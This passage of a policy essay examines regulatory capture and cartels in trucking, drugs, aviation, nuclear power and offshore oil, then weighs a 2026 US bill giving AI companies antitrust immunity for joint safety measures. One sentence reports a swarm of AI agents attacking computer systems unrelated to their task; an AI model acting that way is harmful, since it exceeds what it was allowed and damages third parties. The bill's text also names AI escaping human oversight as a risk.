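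Feroz and his colleagues used company accounts instead. They found that textile and clothing companies got more revenue from their resources after 1981, when the Supreme Court upheld the rule, and they credit the modern machinery that mills installed to comply. They also concluded that smaller companies bore more of the cost. Their main evidence is that larger companies were more efficient, but that could have other causes.

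The cotton dust rule helped workers, whatever it did to small mills. *Cotton dust regulation*, by the economist Kip Viscusi, found that the rule improved workers' health about as much as expected and cost much less than forecast, though still far more than he thought the improvement was worth. Viscusi later observed that large textile companies stopped asking for changes once they had paid to comply, and he inferred that they valued the barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also last because the public likes it or because American laws are hard to change.

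Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, looked for gains from regulation in American manufacturing from 1974 to 1978. They reasoned that a rule can burden some firms more than others in two ways. Compliance may cost small firms more per unit produced, and earlier research had found that small coal mines closed after a 1969 safety law. Regulators may also treat firms differently. OSHA inspected small and non-union workplaces more heavily per worker, and environmental law was stricter for new plants and plants in regions with clean air than for old factories in the North and Midwest.

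Bartel and Thomas measured regulation by OSHA's fines and by spending on pollution control, then estimated how the effect of regulation on pay and profits varied between industries. At average levels of enforcement, regulation raised pay in the industry most concentrated in the North and Midwest by 5.4 percent relative to pay in the industry least concentrated there. Workers in industries with large workplaces and strong unions also gained.

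The profit results give less support to the idea that big business benefits. In an industry with average unionization and location, the estimated effect on profits was negative at every workplace size listed. It was positive only in the most unionized or most northern industries. OSHA's tendency to inspect small firms more heavily had also largely disappeared by 1978.

These figures compare whole industries, so they can't show that one company gained at the expense of a smaller rival. Bartel and Thomas admitted that their case for "predation" was, strictly speaking, incomplete because they had not weighed the rules' benefits. Carpenter and Moss also object that uneven effects don't establish intent. The tighter standards for new plants, for example, plainly favour incumbents, but there is an innocent reason for them, since building a clean factory is usually cheaper than converting a dirty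 one.

### New drugs

The 1962 drug law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half, and that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that innovation fell further at small companies than at large ones. Later research found that the FDA decided faster on applications from companies that had submitted more of them.

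Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, sets out the model behind his argument that an agency with no favourites could produce this pattern. The agency wants to protect its reputation for keeping the public safe. It watches evidence about a drug accumulate and decides when to stop and approve it, knowing that an approval is costly to reverse. By time *t* the harm it has observed is

*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*),

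where *μ* is the drug's true danger and *σz*(*t*) is random noise. The first term grows in proportion to time and the noise only with its square root, so the agency learns more about the danger the longer it waits. But waiting annoys the company and any patients who want the drug.

A simplified example shows why a familiar company gets a quicker answer. Suppose approving a drug is worth 70 points to the agency, minus the harm the drug does, and waiting for another trial loses 5 points. The agency knows from long experience that an established company's drug will do 60 points of harm. Approving it now is worth 10 points, and another trial would reveal nothing, so the agency approves it. A newcomer's drug is equally likely to do no harm or 100 points of harm, so approving it now is worth 20 points on average. But the agency would learn from another trial whether the drug is harmful, and could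 then approve it only if it is safe. That is worth 35 points on average, or 30 after subtracting the loss from waiting. The agency therefore makes the newcomer wait, even though its drug would do less harm on average.

The first drug for a disease also has an advantage in the model. If patients have no treatment and are well organized, the agency might lose 20 points by waiting, rather than 5. The trial is then worth only 15, so the agency approves the newcomer's drug at once. When the next drug for that disease arrives, patients already have a treatment and put less pressure on the agency, so it can wait for the trial.

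Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, studied 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006. They found that later drugs for a disease took longer to review. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a drug's place in the queue was associated with 3.6 more months of review. The pattern depended heavily on the disease and not on the company, which fits pressure from patients better than capture by industry.

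The study covers only drugs that the FDA approved, so it leaves out newcomers that failed or gave up. An innocent delay can also do as much damage as a corrupt one. Carpenter points out that a delay an established company can absorb may badly hurt a start-up with a single product.

### The 737 MAX and Deepwater Horizon

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the safety of American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its checking because they know the designs and the agency is short of engineers. On the 737 MAX, Boeing installed software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor, and made it much more powerful during development. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about this change, and they agreed to leave the software out of the manual. Boeing wanted to avoid extra training because it had promised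 Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if its pilots needed simulator training.

Bad sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA.

So the FAA partly resembled the honest agency that approved the truckers' $60 rate because it didn't know the true cost. But the FAA knew so little partly because it had delegated so much, and the industry had lobbied for more delegation. A law that President Trump signed about three weeks before the first crash pushed the agency to delegate even more. Ignorance is also a poor excuse for what the agency did between the crashes. Its own analysis suggested that the design, if left unfixed, might cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime,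 but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore oil, had a different weakness. It policed the safety of the same companies that leased the seabed from it and paid it billions of dollars in royalties. In April 2010 a blowout at a BP well destroyed the rig Deepwater Horizon, killed 11 workers and released oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. A *Wall Street Journal* column quoted by Carpenter and Moss called the agency "a rubber stamp for BP". The Interior Department's inspector general had found that inspectors took gifts from companies and that one inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

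The gifts are evidence of corruption, but they don't show that the industry obtained weaker rules. The agency's long failure to require companies to run formal safety-management programmes is better evidence of that. The agency raised the idea in the early 1990s, the industry preferred a voluntary standard, and the programmes were still voluntary when the well blew out. BP had written to oppose a mandatory version the year before. This comes close to the proof Carpenter and Moss ask for, although nobody can say whether a mandatory programme would have prevented the blowout.

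Moss and Carpenter also cite Christopher Carrigan's finding that some of the pressure to favour oil companies came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency aims that could conflict. For example, an inspector who stopped a well also stopped the royalties from it. After the spill the Interior Department broke up the agency and gave revenue, leasing and safety to separate offices.

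### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and the reactor partly melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the lesson had never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It collects reports of such events and circulates the lessons. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and the insurer that the utilities jointly own considers the grades when setting premiums.

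Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The utilities had an unusually strong reason to care about the safety of one another's plants. Under American law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all other reactors must help pay, with a limit of more than $100 million per reactor. A second meltdown might also have turned the public against all the utilities.

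Utilities that ran nuclear reactors had little reason to hide what they knew from each other. Most were local monopolies, and state regulators set their rates, so a utility lost no customers by helping another run its reactor better. For the same reason, they had less opportunity to form a price cartel when they met than airlines or steelmakers did.

Even so, the institute sometimes needed the government behind it, because it could shame a member but had no power to close a reactor. It criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety agency, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then sent the utility's directors a scathing report on its managers, and the top executives left.

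Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit, because the commission had also tightened its rules and operators had gained experience. Avoiding shutdowns also saved the utilities money, so they would have wanted to reduce them anyway.

The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling and warned against putting it under the industry's lobbying association, but the oil companies set up their safety centre there in 2011. Oil companies also compete for leases and guard their technology, so they have more to lose than the utilities did by being frank with one another.

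### Airline accidents after price regulation ended

Defenders of price regulation argued that competing airlines would cut spending on maintenance and training. Airline deregulation in 1978 provides a good test, because Congress ended the control of fares and entry but left the FAA's safety powers in place. By Alfred Kahn's figures, accident rates were 20 to 45 percent lower from 1979 to 1990 than in the years before deregulation, depending on the measure. Kahn had helped bring about deregulation, but other researchers also found that flying continued to get safer.

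Flying had been getting safer for decades, so competition may not have made it any safer. But the record is evidence against the claim that airlines needed protected profits to fly safely. Lower fares probably also saved some lives by leading people to fly instead of drive, since driving is far more dangerous per mile.

The worry about cutting corners still had some basis. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines, especially small ones, had more accidents. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins reported in 1989 that the new jet airlines had a worse safety record than the established ones. In 1996 a plane belonging to ValuJet, a three-year-old low-fare airline, crashed in Florida and killed 110 people. FAA staff had suggested three months earlier that the agency consider making ValuJet requalify for its licence, but the agency had not done so. The FAA then had a legal duty to promote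 aviation as well as to police it, and Congress removed the duty to promote it later that year.

Nuclear power provides a second test. From the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and many reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman found no sign that safety worsened at these plants, and it may have improved on some measures.

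But competition with Airbus was one reason Boeing hurried the 737 MAX and resisted extra pilot training. Inspectors can check an airline's maintenance records or count a reactor's shutdowns, but the FAA could not easily check software whose power over the plane Boeing had not fully disclosed. Competition seems most dangerous where companies can save money on something the regulator can't see, and higher profits alone would not make it visible.

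Uneven evidence makes it harder to say which kind of agency is captured more. After Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, people could see what happened to fares. No government has abolished aircraft certification or reactor licensing, so there is no comparable evidence of how many more people would die without them. A lax safety agency can look successful for years until a disaster, and an overcautious one may never attract attention. Safety agencies may seem less captured partly because their failures are harder to measure.

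## The proposed exemptions for AI safety agreements

The utilities that founded the nuclear operators' institute could tell one another about their mistakes because they hardly competed, whereas the leading AI companies are rivals. Several of these companies have suggested that antitrust law keeps them from working together on security. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (D) and Jim Banks (R) introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act to let them do so. Representatives Bob Latta (R) and George Whitesides (D) introduced it in the House.

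### What the bill would allow

The U.S. Senate bill lists six "covered" risks. The first four are that AI could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon; that it could disrupt critical infrastructure; that it could escape the control of the people responsible for overseeing it; and that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea could steal, copy or develop it in a way that seriously threatens national security. The fifth is that AI could improve itself in a way that creates a substantial danger of one of those outcomes, and the sixth is that security could be weak enough to let intruders in.

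The bill protects companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. It also protects agreements to delay or limit the development, training, release or use of AI to reduce such a risk, as long as the companies first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and because the bill sets no waiting period, they could begin the restriction the same day they sent the notice.

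The protection is an affirmative defence, which a company has to prove after someone sues it. The company must show that, more likely than not, it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk, though other purposes may have played an insubstantial part. The defence applies in suits by private plaintiffs as well as by the government.

The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the department showed that the agreement was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. It might argue, for example, that a pause by American companies would help China catch up. If neither condition were met, the agreement would stand, however much it cost customers.

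Office of Senator Banks (2026) describes the bill as preserving existing protections against price-fixing and monopolization, but the bill's explicit ban on price-fixing, market division and boycotts applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to coordinated delays. This probably matters little for prices, since companies could hardly prove that they fixed a price purely for safety. The effect on boycotts is less clear. The bill protects agreements to limit "artificial intelligence" without specifying whose, so cloud companies might agree not to rent computers to a developer they considered reckless. They could claim the defence if they had notified the department and could prove their motive. Such an agreement would resemble the exclusion of plastic conduit more than a company's decision to hold back its own product.

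### Earlier drafts and the defence bill

In June, Latta had offered an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have required companies to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Either agency could have removed the immunity by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

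On July 13 Schiff and Banks filed a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but dropped the FTC from the notice requirement. The *Congressional Record* shows that the Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, where amendments wait until a senator calls them up. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation.

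The separate bill followed ten days later. It directly protects agreements to delay AI, whereas the earlier drafts protected the exchange of information and assistance used to coordinate a delay. It also drops the June draft's second ground for removing immunity, unreasonable harm to competition. Companies can rely more safely on an immunity that an agency can't cancel by its own finding, but only the dropped ground would have let officials consider what customers lose.

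The Senate bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026)). The House version went to the House Judiciary Committee and had gone no further by August, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Five Republicans and four Democrats had co-sponsored the House version (AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026)).

### The supporters' case

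Just Security describes a collective-action problem, in which a company that takes longer to test a model loses ground to its competitors. Suppose two companies are each ready to release a model, and three more months of testing would make a disaster less likely. Each company values the lower risk at $1 billion for every company that waits. If both wait, each loses $1 billion in postponed sales. If only one waits, it loses $3 billion in business to the other. One company's results are then:

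| | The other waits | The other releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It waits | gains $1 billion | loses $2 billion |
| It releases | gains $4 billion | $0 |

Each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does. So both release at once, even though each would prefer that both wait. An agreement to wait would solve the problem.

The same numbers could apply to a cartel. Suppose the extra testing were useless, but a slower race let companies spend less on research, so that each gained $1 billion for every company that waited. The companies would want an agreement just as much and would be just as unable to wait alone. Robert Timm used the same argument, that companies can't hold back alone, to support the airlines' capacity agreements. So even if rivals can't slow down without an agreement, the public may not benefit from one.

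The most specific evidence that antitrust law hinders AI safety agreements comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It concerns distillation, the training of a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese companies have used deceptive accounts to distill American models, then released the resulting models for anyone to download and alter. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that foreign models used to trail American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trail by four to six, partly because of distillation.

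A company that detects such a campaign could warn others about the accounts and network addresses involved. Meserole said that antitrust law had made the Forum's members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) quoted Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI as saying that with legal protection, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

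Gandhi's word "excuse" is apt, because rivals may keep quiet for commercial reasons and blame the law. Meserole also speaks for the companies that would receive the immunity. But his testimony describes particular conversations that did not happen, so it is more useful than a general complaint about uncertainty.

Distillation also takes customers from the companies whose models are copied. A company that helped block it would be protecting its revenue as well as national security, and would have to persuade a court that the financial motive was insubstantial. A strict reading of the purpose test could therefore exclude the cooperation for which supporters have the best evidence. Just Security acknowledges that existing law presumably allows some sharing, and suggests agency guidance as a good first step.

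Its case for coordinated delay rests partly on government testing. A recent executive order asks companies to give the government 30 days to review a new model before release. Several might offer more time if they knew their competitors would too. That is plausible, but Congress could instead require every company to allow a longer review.

### From a waiver to legislation

Public calls to slow AI development grew over the summer. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examined Anthropic's suggestion of a coordinated and verified pause and warned that antitrust law might prevent it. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

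In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the danger from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

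Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. The second step needed the government's help because some of the most useful coordination was "legally challenging".

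In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law instead. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. It would also limit how fast AI could build better AI, perhaps by making a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

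Such a law would be a government order rather than a permitted agreement, so companies would not have to negotiate with one another over how long to wait. The main danger would be raising rivals' costs, rather than collusion as in the September proposal, because a small developer may pay nearly as much as a large one for an assessment or a team of evaluators.

### The opponents' case

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, objected to companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy called his remarks the first public sign of how the Trump administration viewed the September proposal, though Ferguson did not name Anthropic and said the president would set AI policy. Law360's headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view, using business slang in which a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. Law360 describes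 the companies as seeking a broad exemption, but Amodei asked for a narrow one.

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". No agency that could favour anyone exists under the plan yet, so his criticism is best read as a prediction, though the history of other industries makes it a reasonable worry.

A senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

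Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies can share safety information without colluding. She says the threat of lawsuits already discourages dangerous products because investors won't fund a company that faces ruinous damages. An industry allowed to collude could escape that pressure. She also wants state attorneys general and private plaintiffs to keep their power to sue, in case the industry captures a federal agency.

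The bill would not change the law on injuries and defective products, so it would keep the liability that Teachout values. Companies might still weaken that liability by agreeing on a low common standard and then telling courts that everyone followed it. And liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, which could be far less than the damage from the disasters the bill describes.

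Most of the antitrust experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One expected Congress to write an incoherent law. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it as the technology changes. A third thought a standards organization could handle safety within existing law, while a fourth wanted the government to regulate AI before release because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one would accept an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published their answers without names or a count, so the poll is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

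Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also sees more room for safety coordination under existing law than the debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. These may be enough for sharing test results. They offer less assurance for an agreement to delay a product, because a court could condemn it outright and customers could sue even if the agencies approved.

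### A lawsuit and a White House accord

On September 18, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleging that the companies agreed to slow down AI development. They argue that slower progress is a restriction on output, and that a subscriber can lose money even if the monthly price stays the same, because the model improves more slowly than it would have under competition.

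Small losses per subscriber could lead to large damages. If a slowdown withheld improvements worth $1 a month to each of ten million subscribers, they would lose $120 million in a year, and a court could triple that to $360 million.

The subscribers still have to prove there was an agreement. According to Axios, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down. A court could consider that public support alongside evidence of private talks or sudden matching delays, but it is not a promise to slow down. The bill would protect such an agreement only if the companies had notified the Justice Department before they began.

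Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, encourages the whole industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. A company that admits evaluators at the government's request promises nothing to a competitor and doesn't have to hold back a product, so it can follow the accord without the antitrust immunity that companies would need to jointly delay their products.

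An accord cannot provide that immunity either, because it is not an act of Congress. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known of and approved their joint programme to buy surplus gasoline. AI companies that used meetings about the accord to agree on release dates would also risk antitrust liability.

### How the bill's safeguards compare

Earlier immunities offer a counterpart for most of the bill's safeguards.

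| | The 2026 bill | Nearest counterpart | Stricter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burden of proof | Companies must prove good faith and purpose | After 1984 the Federal Maritime Commission had to prove that a shipping agreement would do harm | The bill |
| Undisclosed agreements | A delay without notice gets no protection, and customers can sue | A court barred federal damages suits by the car carriers' customers, although the agreement was unfiled | The bill |
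| Advance review | Notice only | The Civil Aeronautics Board had to approve each airline agreement | Counterpart |
| Openness | Notices stay secret | Rivals and consumer groups could watch the airlines' capacity talks | Counterpart |
| Breadth | No explicit requirement to choose the least restrictive option | The Department of Transportation must consider less restrictive alternatives to an airline alliance | Counterpart |
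| Duration | No expiry date | The department limited Delta and Aeroméxico's immunity to five years | Counterpart |

The bill's biggest improvement is that it requires companies to prove their purpose. The Civil Aeronautics Board took the airlines' word that they would not use their spare planes to overwhelm smaller rivals, but an AI company would have to defend its motives in court, where plaintiffs could ask for its internal messages. Under this test, the steel companies that packed the vote on plastic conduit would have had to prove that protecting their sales was at most an insubstantial part of their purpose. The jury found that Allied acted at least partly out of a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but that would not have been enough.

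But a sincere agreement can still be too broad. Companies could delay every new model for a year to fix a problem that affected one kind of model for three months, and still satisfy the purpose test. A judge might infer another motive from the needless breadth, but the bill doesn't require the restriction to be limited to what the danger calls for. Under its 1952 standard, the Civil Aeronautics Board at least had to consider whether a serious need or an important public benefit justified an agreement.

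The power to seek an injunction helps only if someone uses it, and the Federal Maritime Commission, which had a similar power over shipping agreements from 1984, had not used it by 1995. The Justice Department is a more promising supervisor because it fought the airlines' capacity agreements and has no duty to keep AI companies profitable. But its antitrust lawyers would have to judge whether a delay made AI more dangerous. The bill also lets the department use the notices only in connection with injunctions, and withholds them from customers and outside experts who might spot a weak justification.

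The bill also does not require continuing approval, so an agreement could last until the companies ended it or someone persuaded a court to intervene. If an agency had to renew each agreement, it could examine whether the danger had passed, as judges eventually forced the Civil Aeronautics Board to examine the airlines' losses. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, though it is the bill's model, does need periodic renewal by Congress. But an expiry date can also end useful protection for unrelated reasons. ArcaMax reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term extension of that law. The bill does not guarantee members a right to independent action either.

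*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) describes another route, in which a state authorizes the cooperation. The Supreme Court has long held that federal antitrust law does not forbid restraints a state imposes as part of its own policy. Private companies are protected only if the state clearly expresses that policy and actively supervises their conduct, with officials who can reject or change the terms. A state exemption would therefore have to include the continuing review that the federal bill omits, and the state would need officials who understood AI well enough to carry it out.

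## Features of frontier AI markets that raise or lower the risk

An agency would have to supervise an AI safety agreement more closely if the companies could easily turn it into a cartel. The frontier AI market shares some features with industries where cartels lasted and others with industries where they fell apart.

### A few companies with very large computing bills

Cartels are easier to run when they have few members. The truck bureaus had the firmest control where a few firms carried most of the freight. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, June 2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, but warned that Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI could soon end that lead. A pact among these four companies would cover most of the leading American models.

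Leading models also need enormous amounts of computing, and SpaceX's contracts to rent out some of its capacity show how much this costs. Reflection AI, a newer developer, will pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Google will pay $920 million a month (Moon 2026, *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*). Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). The companies later amended that deal, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, put the new payments at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Reflection will pay about a twentieth of that, which is still $1.8 billion a year.

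Incumbents also have to pay for computing, so its cost alone isn't an entry barrier. It becomes one if newcomers can't raise the money, or if they can rent capacity only from a competitor that would prefer to keep them out. But the rental market also makes entry easier, because a newcomer such as Reflection can train a model without first building a data centre.

Much of the cost of a data centre, like that of a ship or an airliner, stays the same whether or not customers use it. If AI companies ever own more capacity than they can fill, they will have the same motive that led American, TWA and United to cut flights together in 1971.

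### Rivals that supply one another

Anthropic rents much of its computing from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now earns more than half its money from renting computing to those two companies, and that Elon Musk has sidelined some of SpaceX's own AI projects.

Shishene Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the AI industry, argued in a 2026 ProMarket article that competition can weaken when one AI developer rents computing to a rival. Suppose SpaceX's Grok could win a customer from Anthropic's Claude and earn $100. If Anthropic then rented less computing from SpaceX, and SpaceX lost $60 of profit as a result, SpaceX would gain only $40 by winning the customer. In practice the effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic pays a fixed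 monthly sum and SpaceX could rent scarce chips to someone else.

Jing also worries that a supplier can see how much computing a customer uses and when it trains its models, and can threaten to cut off that computing. SpaceX could use that threat to discourage price cuts, as the truckers could with their shared depot, though it would be threatening its largest customer. In May, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Under the terms Anthropic disclosed in October, neither can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so the threat is weaker for now.

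The chipmaker Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and xAI, and sells the chips that they and their competitors need. Jing knows of no public evidence that Nvidia has favoured the companies it partly owns. Shared suppliers can be harmless, as the railroads' flatcar pool appears to be, but little can be learned about a railroad's plans from the flatcars it uses. A computing supplier may learn more about its customers, for example that one has started training a large model.

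### Researchers, officials and lobbyists

AI companies compete for the same small group of researchers, which gives them a reason to make agreements like those between Apple and Google not to cold-call each other's engineers. A pacing agreement could hold down pay even without such a promise, because companies that have agreed to move slowly have less reason to outbid each other for staff.

Governments want to hire some of the same people as AI companies but can't match the pay. Von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, warns that the resulting lack of expertise invites "informational capture", in which regulators depend on companies for information. Such dependence can contribute to disasters, as when the FAA relied on Boeing to check the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed. The remedies also have drawbacks. For instance, officials can learn by working at a company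 for a time, but they may then hope to return for a better-paid job.

The companies also spend heavily on lobbying. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold 2026) puts Meta's lobbying spending that quarter at $5.9 million, though not all of it was on AI. The campaign group Tech Oversight says large technology companies gave more than $190 million to super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums, for the 2026 midterm elections.

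These totals are poor measures of influence because they combine companies that want different things, including some that, as POGO notes, favour more oversight. They are also small compared with what is at stake. The $7.5 million would pay for less than two hours of the computing Anthropic has agreed to rent from SpaceX, so the companies could easily spend far more if a rule threatened them.

### Whether companies want strict rules or weak ones

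*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with policy experts, conducted in early 2024. None of the experts worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Most did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider, as an important route of influence. In 13 they named direct advocacy, such as private meetings, and in nine they mentioned companies withholding or selecting information.

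Experts in only three interviews discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two doubted it. One said developers weren't trying to protect their products from newcomers because they hadn't yet turned those products into successful businesses. That reason is much weaker now that Anthropic can commit billions of dollars a month to one supplier. The other expert thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars.

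*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts ways of influencing regulation into 27 mechanisms and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape came second, with 15 articles. Both are arguments for weaker rules rather than for barriers to entry.

But the count doesn't measure how much capture occurs, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. They took 25 of the articles from a set that researchers had collected because it concerned corporate influence. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of those articles but in only 3 percent of the 75 Reuters articles they sampled more systematically. For 35 articles, the two independent readers initially agreed on none of the mechanisms, though they later settled their differences. The mechanisms also include exaggerating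 what a product can do, which falls far short of the proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss require.

Together, the two studies suggest that companies have more often sought weak rules than strict ones. But the studies can't rule out that the same companies would welcome a strict rule that their rivals found harder to meet. One expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require their existing practices, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them.

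### Close followers and the reward for cheating

Other features of the market make a cartel harder to sustain. One is that the lead changes often, and a company that expects to lead next year has less reason to accept a pact that freezes today's positions. In a comparison on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5 percent on a software engineering test, ahead of two earlier Claude models, and then Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with 69.9 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was still ahead on a test of business tasks.

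Prices have also fallen. AI developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. In April 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for its restricted Mythos Preview model. In June it charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5, a public model with added safeguards, according to Quartz (2026). The more capable Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Newer models can use more tokens on the same job, so the cost of a finished task may have fallen by less. Falling prices don't prove that competition is working, since air fares fell for decades under the Civil Aeronautics Board.

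Companies outside a pact would limit what its members could charge. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are some months behind the best closed ones, and many of them are Chinese. Just Security reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the gap in cyber capabilities narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Shipping conferences faced similar competition from independent lines.

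Those followers also make a sincere safety pact less useful. If American companies held back a dangerous capability for a year, others might release it within seven months, without the safeguards that a company can attach to a model on its own servers. But the gap could widen under such a pact, because followers learn partly by distilling stronger models, and withholding those models would slow them too. Open-weight competition may therefore restrain a joint delay less than the current gap suggests.

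AI products are also hard to compare, which makes it difficult for companies to agree on prices or quality. In Anthropic's table, even the scores on a single cybersecurity test come from different tasks for each company. But a release date would be as easy to check as the air freight cartel's surcharge, so product complexity protects more against price-fixing than against an agreement to delay releases.

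AI companies would find it harder to check whether a rival had stopped training. The earlier condition for a stable cartel assumes that the others can punish a cheat by competing away its future profits, but a company that trains in secret may gain a lasting lead. Suppose two companies each earn $1 billion a month under a pact to stop training. One secretly trains for six months, then releases a model that earns it $1.8 billion a month until the other catches up, after which each earns $500 million a month. Over three years, the cheat earns $36.6 billion if catching up takes a year and $28.8 billion if it takes six months, compared with $36 billion for keeping the pact.

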